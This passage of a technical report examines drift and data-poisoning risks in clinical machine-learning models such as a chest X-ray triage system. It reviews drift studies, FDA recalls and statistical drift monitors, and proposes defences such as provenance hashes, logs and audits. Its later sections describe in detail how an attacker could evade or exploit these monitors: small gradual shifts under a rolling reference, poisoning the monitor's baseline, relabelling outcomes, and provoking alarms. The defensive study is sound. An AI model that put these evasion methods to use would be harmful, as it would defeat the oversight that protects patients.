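Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. The large changes came with the pandemic, when telehealth replaced many office visits and hospital admissions fell. Retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

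The false alarms also affected a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false alarms among high-risk veterans who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%. An administrator who tracked only the share receiving visits would have had no reason to suspect the model. Kolla and colleagues published their results in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes they analysed, and they do not report whether VA staff had noticed the problem sooner.

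A model's AUROC also stayed stable while its bed predictions got worse in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. The researchers trained the model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 of the training period, but the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the error to expect on new visits because the model had learned from the same visits it was tested on. Still, AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them well and give a bed manager the wrong number of beds.

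### Four unchanged models in daily use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It followed four models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their alarm thresholds.

| Model | AUROC in validation | AUROC in first 6 months of use | AUROC after 6 months | Calibration slope in validation | Calibration slope after 6 months |
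|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from CT and MRI | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread as widely as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The sepsis model's slope fell to 0.69. Its intercept, a second measure of calibration, fell from about zero to −0.41, which means its predictions had also become too high overall. If both values come from the same regression, a patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 63%. A hospital that sends a team to every patient with a predicted risk above 70% would then send it to some whose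 actual risk is below 70%.

The sepsis model's calibration worsened before its AUROC did. In the first six months, its AUROC fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell to 0.86.

Kopanitsa found that the loss of calibration was associated with missing inputs in all four models and with late data in three of them, but had little to do with changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute-care models, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished clinical notes. These associations don't prove that the gaps caused the decline, but a model that gets less information than it did in training would be expected to do worse.

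An intruder who delayed laboratory results would leave the same pattern in the data. Kopanitsa's measurements could show that results arrived late, but not whether the laboratory was short of staff or someone had tampered with the server.

The delay before accuracy could be measured depended on the task. Confirmed sepsis diagnoses typically took 3 to 14 days to reach the record, outcomes for the imaging model took 7 to 30 days, and outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks. Missing inputs were visible immediately, so they are useful for the monitoring methods in the next section.

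Kopanitsa is the sole author, and the four anonymous models come from one organisation, so other researchers can't easily check the results or judge how typical they are. The imaging model works from measurements that software extracts from CT and MRI scans, so it is only a rough guide to how the performance of a model that analyses whole X-rays would change over time.

### Drift or a poor fit from the start

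The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent test of the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model. The model missed two of every three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven of every eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). Low scores like these are evidence of drift only if the model once did better on patients at the same hospital.

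Chest X-ray models can have the same problem. Kopanitsa cites a study by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia detector did well in internal tests but much worse at some other hospitals. The detector had learned features that identified the hospital rather than the disease. It could have performed poorly from its first day at a new site, without any change in that site's patients or equipment.

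Kopanitsa's table probably mixes the two effects. The imaging model's AUROC fell by 0.07 in total, but 0.03 of that came in the first six months, when a mismatch between the validation data and live use would appear. The later fall from 0.83 to 0.79 is better evidence of drift. Nearly all of the sepsis model's loss came after the first six months.

The distinction matters for security because the two problems require different investigations. Suppose a hospital first measures the X-ray triage model's AUROC after two years and gets 0.79, against 0.86 in the manufacturer's brochure. The model may never have suited the hospital's scanners, it may have drifted, or someone may have poisoned a quarterly update. A measurement on the hospital's own patients from the first month would rule out some of these explanations, but it can be made later only if the hospital has kept the old images, outcomes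 and model version.

These studies can't show what share of clinical models drift in a typical year. The VA score held steady for two years before the pandemic, while all four of Kopanitsa's models declined. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this figure isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. A usable base rate would require a random sample of deployed models, each measured from its first day.

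### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Regulatory records cover many more products, though in less detail. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

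*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, some more than once. The study counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, for a total of 182. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 involved delayed or lost functions, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

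Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices instead of events. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. Both this group and Lee and colleagues worked from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, so the result does not independently confirm Lee and colleagues' figure. Ren and colleagues also took their recall counts from Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

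Ren and colleagues combined American adverse-event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries to examine what had gone wrong. Among the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of software problems, and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. A device could have several kinds of problem, and the reports did not necessarily describe the fault that led to its recall.

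Both groups found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. This difference and the early timing of the recalls suggest that many resulted from faults present when the devices went on sale, not from drift.

These categories cannot separate attacks from other failures, because a poisoned model, a drifted model and a badly designed one would all appear as diagnostic errors or wrong output. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. If the triage manufacturer found a damaged version and replaced it in the next quarterly release, the event would not appear in their count.

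### What an adverse-event report can record

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, using a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two product types, blood glucose monitors and systems that identify bacteria, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. They also state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but their own counts contradict this, because the four largest product types together account for only 82%.

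The number of adverse event reports is a poor guide to how safe a device is. A device may have many reports because its company reports diligently or because it has many users, and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, but problems can also go unreported. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage product that doctors find unhelpful and ignore, which nobody reports because it hasn't injured anyone or visibly broken.

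The form has three event types: malfunction, injury and death. Babic and colleagues conclude that it gives a manufacturer no way to report drift, because a change in the patient population is not an adverse event. Drift also can't be seen in a single case. A model that gives a patient an 80% chance of disease may still be right if the patient is healthy, since one in five such patients should be. But if only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, something is wrong. The form takes one event at a time, so it has no place to report a pattern across patients.

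Tampering is also hard to report because people can describe only what they noticed. A radiologist who finds a scan showing a collapsed lung at the bottom of the reading list sees a wrong score and would report a malfunction. A special code for tampering would help only if somebody had already investigated and found the cause.

Gaps in the reports would make such an investigation harder. All 943 omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted its date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. Most of these fields were missing more often than in reports on other devices. An investigator who suspected an intruder at one hospital would first want to know whether the wrong scores came from that hospital and when they began, but the public database often lacked this information.

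Even a report's stated outcome can be misleading about the device's role. Two reports, both for the glucose monitor, were labeled "death", but nothing indicated that the device was involved in either case. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but it later attributed the miss to a human analyst, not the software. If an analyst's mistake can be reported as a software fault, these reports are unlikely to distinguish a software fault from sabotage.

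### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals that test their models on their own patients could find problems that never reach the FDA. The best figures on this testing come from the American Hospital Association's surveys. A University of Minnesota research brief summarises a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals that responded in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy, and 44% evaluated them for bias.

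The share of hospitals that count as checking their models depends heavily on how many models they have to check. In the 2024 survey round, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI reported checking at least some models for bias, but only 57% checked most or all of them. For accuracy, the figures were 82% and 71%, and 79% reported some monitoring after installation. All of these figures are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully report that it checks accuracy whether it tested once before installation or tests every month.

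The bias figures are more relevant to targeted poisoning, which a hospital would find only by comparing the model's results across groups of patients, though neither kind of check would find a backdoor.

Use has grown since these surveys. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 81% used some form of AI. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations (73%), and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. The earlier questions about accuracy and bias covered predictive models, so the answers reveal little about how carefully hospitals check the note-writing software.

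### The missing record of attacks

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues list a deliberate attack on a model among the causes they found. This is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because neither group was looking for them and the recall system wasn't built to find them. Abtahi and colleagues also had no known clinical case of an attack to draw on.

An often-cited early example from outside medicine is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users steered it into posting abuse. It is an imperfect example of poisoning because Tay would also repeat phrases on request. Its posts were public, so people noticed the failure within hours. A clinical model's scores, by contrast, go into confidential records, where an error caused by poisoning looks like any other error.

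The lack of recorded attacks on clinical models may mean that such attacks are rare. Criminals who break into a hospital's network can demand a ransom within days, whereas poisoning a model takes months to have an effect and brings in no money by itself. An intruder who wants to hurt patients also has quicker methods. Insiders are best placed to poison a model, but most do not want to harm patients and would risk their careers by doing so.

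Alternatively, attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them. This is plausible because backdoors passed ordinary tests in the experiments described earlier, and because adverse-event reports and hospital checks have gaps. But these findings would be the same if no attacks had happened, so they explain why the records are uninformative without giving any reason to believe that attacks are common.

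A calculation shows how much depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that no case has come to light among the 1,450 authorised devices, and that each poisoned model has a probability d of being recognised and made public. If k models were poisoned, the probability of complete silence is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If d were 50%, there would be only about a 3% chance that five poisoned models all stayed secret, so the absence of public cases would be good evidence that very few models were poisoned. If d were 5%, 58 models, or 4% of all devices, could be poisoned and there would still be a 5% chance that no case became public. Nobody has measured d for clinical models. The records described above suggest that it is low, especially for backdoors, so the absence of public cases could mean either that attacks are rare or that they go undetected. Rarity is still the simpler explanation because it doesn't assume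 hidden events, but a manufacturer shouldn't use it as a reason to skip cheap controls.

Drift monitoring has a similar limit, because it can show that a model's inputs or accuracy changed but not whether anyone intended the change. Natural drift is common enough that it can hide an attack. Suppose that in a given year, 50 of the triage model's 200 hospitals have a drift alarm with a natural cause, and one has an alarm caused by an attacker. An engineer who always blames new equipment or different patients will be right in 50 of 51 cases and miss the only attack. To identify it, the engineer needs other evidence, such as a log of who changed the images or a provenance record that no longer matches them.

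Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by taking a random sample of deployed models and comparing their training images with the originals in the hospitals' archives. If they examined 60 models and found no unexplained alterations, that would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 5% of deployed models had been poisoned in this way. The audit would still miss any image altered before it was archived.

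## Detecting drift, and attacks that hide in it

Random audits of deployed models would be slow and rare. Between audits, manufacturers and hospitals can run drift monitors, programs that compare recent data with a reference dataset and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. A monitor may compare the model's inputs or outputs, or check the model's answers against diagnoses once they are confirmed.

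### Comparing inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is the simplest comparison of inputs. Staff take one quantity, such as patient age or image brightness, divide its range into bins, and compare the share of patients in each bin then and now. If e is a bin's share in the reference dataset and a is its share in the recent data, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

summed over the bins. The index is zero when the shares match. Many users set the alarm at 0.2, which is a convention that takes no account of how many patients there are. If both groups come from the same population and each has 100 patients in four bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.06. With 2,000 patients in each group, it produces about 0.003.

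The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, F and G:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

For two groups of n patients, chance produces a D above about 1.36√(2/n) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.086 for groups of 500. One customer of the triage model takes 12,500 X-rays in a quarter, and for groups of that size the limit is 0.017. So the quarterly test would raise an alarm over a shift of two percentage points, which may well be harmless.

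Models with many inputs need many tests, which produce more false alarms. If staff test 48 inputs every week at the 5% level, they can expect two or three false alarms a week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) points out that testing inputs separately also misses changes in how they are related. For example, if a fault attached every blood result to the wrong patient, the distribution of results would not change.

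Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records or images at once. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so a neural network first reduces each image to a few hundred numbers. Given a function k that measures how similar two images are,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are reference images and y and y′ are recent ones. If nothing has changed, images are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the program shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often a random division gives a value at least as large. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, describes medical uses of both MMD and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, along with a simpler test on the information stored with each image, such as the patient's sex and the angle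 of view.

### Comparing outputs and following trends

The same tests also work on a model's outputs. The triage model produces one score per image, so comparing scores is much easier than comparing images. But neither comparison can detect pure concept drift, such as a new guideline on which findings are urgent, because the images and scores stay the same. Both would probably also miss a backdoor, because few images contain the trigger.

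Control charts follow one quantity over time and accumulate evidence of a small, lasting change. The CUSUM chart keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is how far this week's value lies above normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, and a second chart does the same for falls. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation causes an alarm after about 10 weeks on average. A rule that looks at each week separately and raises an alarm at three standard deviations would take about 44.

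At these settings, a hospital with no drift gets a false alarm about once every nine years. A manufacturer that runs the charts for 200 hospitals would still get about 22 false alarms a year.

Those rates assume that the normal values vary randomly around a constant level. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which tested monitors on simulated robots, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95% because the monitored signal was unstable even without drift. Hospital data vary with the season and the day of the week, so staff should subtract those patterns before using the chart. Trend rules have had some success in practice. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied them to AI-drawn outlines of organs and bones in a radiotherapy department, where they detected a shift for the upper-arm bone but no other change that the researchers could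 link to altered data or to staff relying too much on the software.

Each hospital needs its own monitor, because pooling hides local changes. If the share of images that the triage model scores as urgent jumps from 5% to 25% at one of the 200 hospitals, the pooled share rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each site, with a way to combine their signals, and tests the design in a simulation with real breast images.

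### Checking against confirmed diagnoses

Only confirmed diagnoses show directly whether a model is still right. Staff can use them to recalculate its accuracy or calibration, but the diagnoses arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study the delay ranged from three days to eight weeks, depending on the task.

A hospital can get answers sooner by paying radiologists to read a sample of X-rays, but an affordable sample may be too small to reveal a decline. If 5% of X-rays are urgent, 400 images contain about 20 urgent ones. A model that detects 90% of urgent findings should catch 18 of them, and one that has declined to 80% should catch 16. But a model that still detects 90% would also catch 16 or fewer about 13% of the time.

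Dividing the sample by age, sex or disease leaves an even smaller sample for each group. This is a problem because, as *TRIAGE* warns, stable average performance can conceal drift in a vulnerable group. The review recommends monitoring inputs and predicted risks while diagnoses are pending, then retesting the model on newly collected patient data.

### Tests on clinical data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early test of drift detection on medical images. It used 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital system took between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looked for 14 findings. When Covid-19 arrived, the model's average AUROC hardly changed, but an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the shift in the data after some delay. The test raised another alarm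 at the end of the first wave because its reference data moved forward with time, so the return to more ordinary patients also counted as a change.

Kore and colleagues also simulated drift by adding extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The monitor raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only after an increase of about 30% in inpatients or patients over 65, and they could not explain the difference. Detecting extra male patients took a 40% increase, and with samples of 500 images the monitor never detected them. A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year collects 4,000 in a month, while one that takes 5,000 a year needs almost ten months.

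*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined drift in health records rather than images. The study applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. This monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but not an upgrade of a third test at two other hospitals. It found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020. A long comparison period can therefore mask a short disturbance, whether a pandemic or an attack causes it.

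An alarm could also start retraining automatically. Subasri and colleagues report that this worked better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic, with an AUROC gain of 0.44. That figure is doubtful and may be a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have averaged at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, but the paper gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model across several groups of diseases.

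None of this establishes that an alarm means harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested that link directly in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes of contrast, blur and rotation at three strengths, and ran two public models on them. Each alarm test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. A monitor of the models' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised a false alarm in one or two of every 30 tests.

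In the most informative part of the study, Badea and colleagues left the images unchanged and altered the model's internal representations in directions that its final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests and the output monitor in none. In two further models, the researchers shifted the outputs by three different amounts. The representation monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

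The best predictor of harm depended on how the researchers measured harm. The average change in predicted probabilities best predicted errors in those probabilities, but for a loss of AUROC it did worse than assuming an average loss. The two main models had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance, and all the changes were artificial. Still, the two further models passed their own quality check and gave the same result on the unchanged outputs, so the evidence that detection and harm are separate is fairly strong. A manufacturer should monitor both images and scores, and treat an alarm from either as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the model has worsened.

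### Shifting the data in small steps

In all of those tests, the data changed without an adversary. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can choose changes it is likely to miss.

Suppose a hospital sorts patients into four equal bins by X-ray contrast, and an intruder on the forwarding server raises the contrast a little each quarter. The monitor sounds an alarm when the PSI reaches 0.2.

| Quarter | Share of patients in each bin | PSI against the previous quarter | PSI against the start |
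|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | – | – |
| 1 | 20 / 25 / 25 / 30% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 15 / 25 / 25 / 35% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 10 / 25 / 25 / 40% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

If the hospital renews the reference dataset every quarter, no step comes near the alarm threshold of 0.2. The alarm sounds only if the reference stays fixed at the starting values, and by then the lowest bin has lost more than half its patients.

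The rolling reference would still be vulnerable with a more sensitive test. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 12,500 images would easily detect each five-percentage-point step in the table, but the intruder could instead move a quarter of a point every week and reach the same total shift in 60 weeks. The hospital takes about 960 X-rays a week, and at that sample size the test needs a gap of about six points to detect a change.

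A fixed reference also flags harmless change. If the shares had moved to 10/25/25/40 because the hospital had opened a new clinic, the PSI would be 0.21 that quarter and every quarter afterwards. Staff would have to ignore the alarm or renew the reference, and renewing it would include anything an attacker had done so far in the new baseline. A fixed reference would also not stop an attacker who made only the second row of changes, which give a PSI of 0.08. But it does limit how far the data can move in total without an alarm, which a rolling reference does not.

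The hospital can compare new data with both a rolling reference and a fixed one. The rolling reference helps staff detect sudden changes even after the data have moved away from the fixed reference, which helps them detect slow changes. When a new fixed reference is justified, staff can keep the old one, compare the two, and record who approved the change and why.

Hinder and colleagues worked out mathematically which changes each arrangement misses. A monitor that compares each week with the one before misses any pattern that repeats weekly. If an intruder altered images every Monday, the monitor could detect the change in the first week, unless he introduced it gradually, but not in later weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed reference from before the attack would reveal the altered Mondays. It would still miss a rearrangement that left each week's mix of images unchanged, such as moving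 all the sickest patients' images from Monday to Friday. Combining monitors with different windows leaves fewer undetectable changes, because every monitor would have to miss the same change.

### Moving the definition of normal

Some monitors learn what is normal from recent data, so an attacker can poison the monitor as well as the model. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied such attacks on a network-traffic monitor and developed a defence.

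The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes a simple case that Kloft and colleagues analysed. The monitor accepts any data point within a distance r of a centre c, the average of the latest n points. When a new point x replaces an old point xᵢ, the centre moves to

c′ = c + (1/n)(x − xᵢ)

An attacker submits points just inside the limit, all on the same side, and each one the monitor accepts moves the centre in that direction. With a window of 1,000 points, the first point moves the centre by about r/1,000. If all the incoming points were the attacker's and the ones they replaced lay around the original centre, about 700 would move it by r. The monitor would then accept points twice as far from the original centre as its original limit allowed. Honest data arriving at the same time would slow the attack, so it is easiest for someone who controls the whole stream from one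 hospital.

Such attacks don't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested neural-network monitors that kept learning while in use on industrial control systems, and concluded that they were robust to poisoning. An attack on the model may also affect the monitor differently. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found this in malware detection, where the drift detector and the classifier use different techniques. An attacker who wants to mislead both may therefore need two compatible attacks.

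### Corrupting the feedback labels

An attacker can also change the labels instead of the images. Suppose the manufacturer uses a program to extract labels for new X-rays from radiologists' reports. Someone who can alter that program or its output could change "urgent" to "routine" for some collapsed lungs. Monitoring the images and scores would not detect this, since neither has changed.

Accuracy checks would detect a change but mislead engineers about its cause. Suppose 1,000 X-rays in a quarter are urgent. The model flags 1,800 images, including 900 of the urgent ones, so half of its flags are correct. The attacker then relabels a random fifth of the urgent images as routine. Of the 900 correct flags, 180 now count as false alarms, and the measured share of correct flags falls from 50% to 40%. The model still appears to find 90% of urgent images, because it flagged 720 of the 800 still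 labeled urgent. The engineers conclude that the model has started raising too many false alarms, and they retrain it on the new labels. If retraining teaches the model to give lower scores to images like the relabeled ones, its measured accuracy improves while patients wait longer.

Models that learn continuously may store some past examples and reuse them at each update to avoid forgetting them. According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a false label in that store does damage repeatedly, because every later update uses it. The triage manufacturer has the same problem whenever it adds a quarter's images to a permanent training set, so the attacker would need access for only one quarter.

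A useful defence is to have radiologists label a small set of recent images outside the normal reporting system. If their labels differ from the reporting system's labels far more than radiologists usually differ from each other, the labels may be at fault rather than the model. The set can also be used to test the model without influence from an attacker on the reporting system.

### Provoking alarms

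Another kind of attacker sets off the alarm deliberately. If an alarm starts retraining on recent data, as in the Toronto study, an attacker can first put poisoned images into the stream and then cause an obvious change in brightness. The monitor correctly detects the change, and the resulting retraining teaches the model from the poisoned images. Requiring people to approve a retrained model removes the automatic step, though they may still approve a bad model.

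Investigating alarms also uses up expert labelling time. Many systems send their most unusual images to experts first because those seem the most informative. If the manufacturer can pay for 1,000 extra readings a quarter and an intruder supplies 900 strange but harmless images, only 100 readings are left for investigating real changes, even if the radiologists recognise every strange image as worthless.

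Repeated false alarms may have a more lasting effect on staff. An intruder could provoke an alarm each week with a harmless change until the hospital raises its PSI limit from 0.2 to 0.3. The slow attack in the table would then stay under the limit even with a fixed reference. Provoking alarms is probably easy, since the representation monitor responded to 90% of even the mildest image changes in tests by Badea and colleagues.

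Responding wrongly to a genuine alarm can also do harm. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which mistaking a change in the images for a change in disease prevalence led to unsuitable corrections and worse calibration. An attacker might exploit this by making one kind of drift look like the other, although nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment.

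### Experiments on adversarial drift

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) reports the most direct experiment on deliberate drift. It distinguishes attacks that insert isolated false records from those that insert a consistent false pattern. Isolated records mainly interfere with a model's adjustment to real drift. A false pattern can also make a detector signal drift that isn't there, and it is harder to filter out because its records resemble one another and don't look like outliers.

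The researchers used 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the records a wrong label. In another they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. They used five standard detectors to determine when a decision-tree model should adapt. With 5% or 10% wrong labels, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. At higher levels the detectors began to fail, and in many cases the model approached random guessing.

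Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal records and treats a lasting change in its reconstruction errors as drift. During training, it reduces the influence of records that look corrupted. With this detector, the model's accuracy did not decline sharply on any stream, even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

The formula for the paper's summary score measures lost accuracy, so a low value should be good, but the text and rankings treat a high value as best. If high values are best, every detector did worse on every stream against the consistent false patterns than against the wrong labels, even though the patterns made up at most 2.5% of a stream, far less than the wrong labels did.

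These results probably overstate the new detector's value against a capable attacker. The wrong labels were random, and the tests included no attack designed to evade the detector. The design also assumes that malicious records will be a small part of the incoming data, while real drift will become increasingly common. That is reasonable for one dishonest source among many, but an intruder on a hospital's forwarding server could alter every image from that hospital.

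None of the 12 streams came from patient care. They included data on particle physics, protein structures and network attacks, and half were artificial. No published study appears to have tested any of these forms of drift exploitation against a monitored clinical model. Research in neighbouring fields is also incomplete. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) listed gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as future work, and *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networked devices, notes that researchers had examined detection of adversarial drift only in isolation, not inside a full system that keeps learning. Arithmetic is enough to show that the small-step attack on a rolling reference works, but it is still unknown how much damage an attacker could do to patients before a doctor or a monitor noticed.

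A useful clinical experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could replay several years of archived X-rays through a model and its monitors. One team would alter some of the images or labels, and another would investigate the alarms without knowing which came from attacks. Some alarms would come from real changes of equipment. Comparing the investigators' results with and without access logs would show how much the logs help.

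### Telling an attack from a natural change

Korycki and Krawczyk state that existing drift detectors can't separate real drift from malicious drift. Their own detector tries to do so from the data, but this can work only when the attacker imitates real drift imperfectly. If an intruder changes images in exactly the way a new X-ray detector would, the data are the same in both cases, so every statistical test gives the same result.

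Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation that monitored the inputs of a model predicting hospital admissions. The monitor flagged a shift in the values of a blood test in mid-2023, but the data could not show the cause. Investigators found that Clalit had switched to a new test kit that March.

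Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much log evidence should change the estimated probability of an attack. In the earlier example, 51 hospitals had drift alarms in a year and an attacker caused one of them, so the odds of an attack were 1 to 50. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators find an unexplained login to the forwarding server in 90% of attacks but in only 2% of natural cases. Finding such a login multiplies the odds by 45 and raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 47%. When attacks are rare, even a fairly reliable clue can leave an attack less likely than a natural cause.

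Provenance can narrow the possible causes further. If the hashes made at the scanner still match when the images reach the model, the change must come from the patients, the scanner, or tampering before the images were hashed. If the hashes don't match and no approved processing step accounts for the difference, drift in the patient population cannot explain the mismatch.

The hospital can also send a fixed set of test images along the same route every week. These images always show the same patients, so a change in their scores means that the route or the model has changed. An intruder who recognised the test images could escape detection by tampering only with other images, so the test images should look like ordinary ones to the server.

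Investigators should check whether a documented cause, such as the new X-ray detectors in the first section's example, explains all of the drift. Engineers can X-ray the same test object with an old and a new detector and measure the difference in contrast. If the new detectors account for a 5% rise but contrast in the clinical images has risen 12%, the rest of the increase needs another explanation.

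Logs are useful only if the people whose actions they record can't edit them, so the hospital should store them on a separate system. Even then, if a technician with permission to change images alters 250 of them, the log will show who did it and when, but someone still has to compare the images with the originals and ask the technician why.

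## How model security fits medical device rules and standards

US law requires most device makers to analyse threats to their products and list the software inside them, but not to sign training images or keep a test set of data from outside hospitals. Manufacturers can cover most of the work on poisoning and drift in documents they already have to write, although a few of the existing rules fit trained models poorly.

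### Which clinical models count as devices

The FDA's device rules cover only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and the Congressional Research Service notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether a product does. Congress has excluded from the definition some software that advises professionals on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exclusion, so the X-ray triage model is a device.

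A program that only drafts consultation notes usually isn't a medical device, although note drafting was the most common use of AI that US hospitals reported in 2025. A product's regulatory status can also change. The FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, and Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's status while the technology stays the same. A hospital that buys a note-taking program should therefore require security evidence from the vendor in the contract, because the FDA has probably not reviewed any.

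### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads the connection requirement broadly, and according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port is enough, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to be used for connecting the device. The triage model receives its images over a hospital network, so it qualifies.

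A manufacturer that asks the FDA to authorise a cyber device has three duties under the section:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, including a procedure for disclosing flaws that outsiders report;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure, with regular updates and faster fixes for critical flaws;
- provide an SBOM, the list of commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the product.

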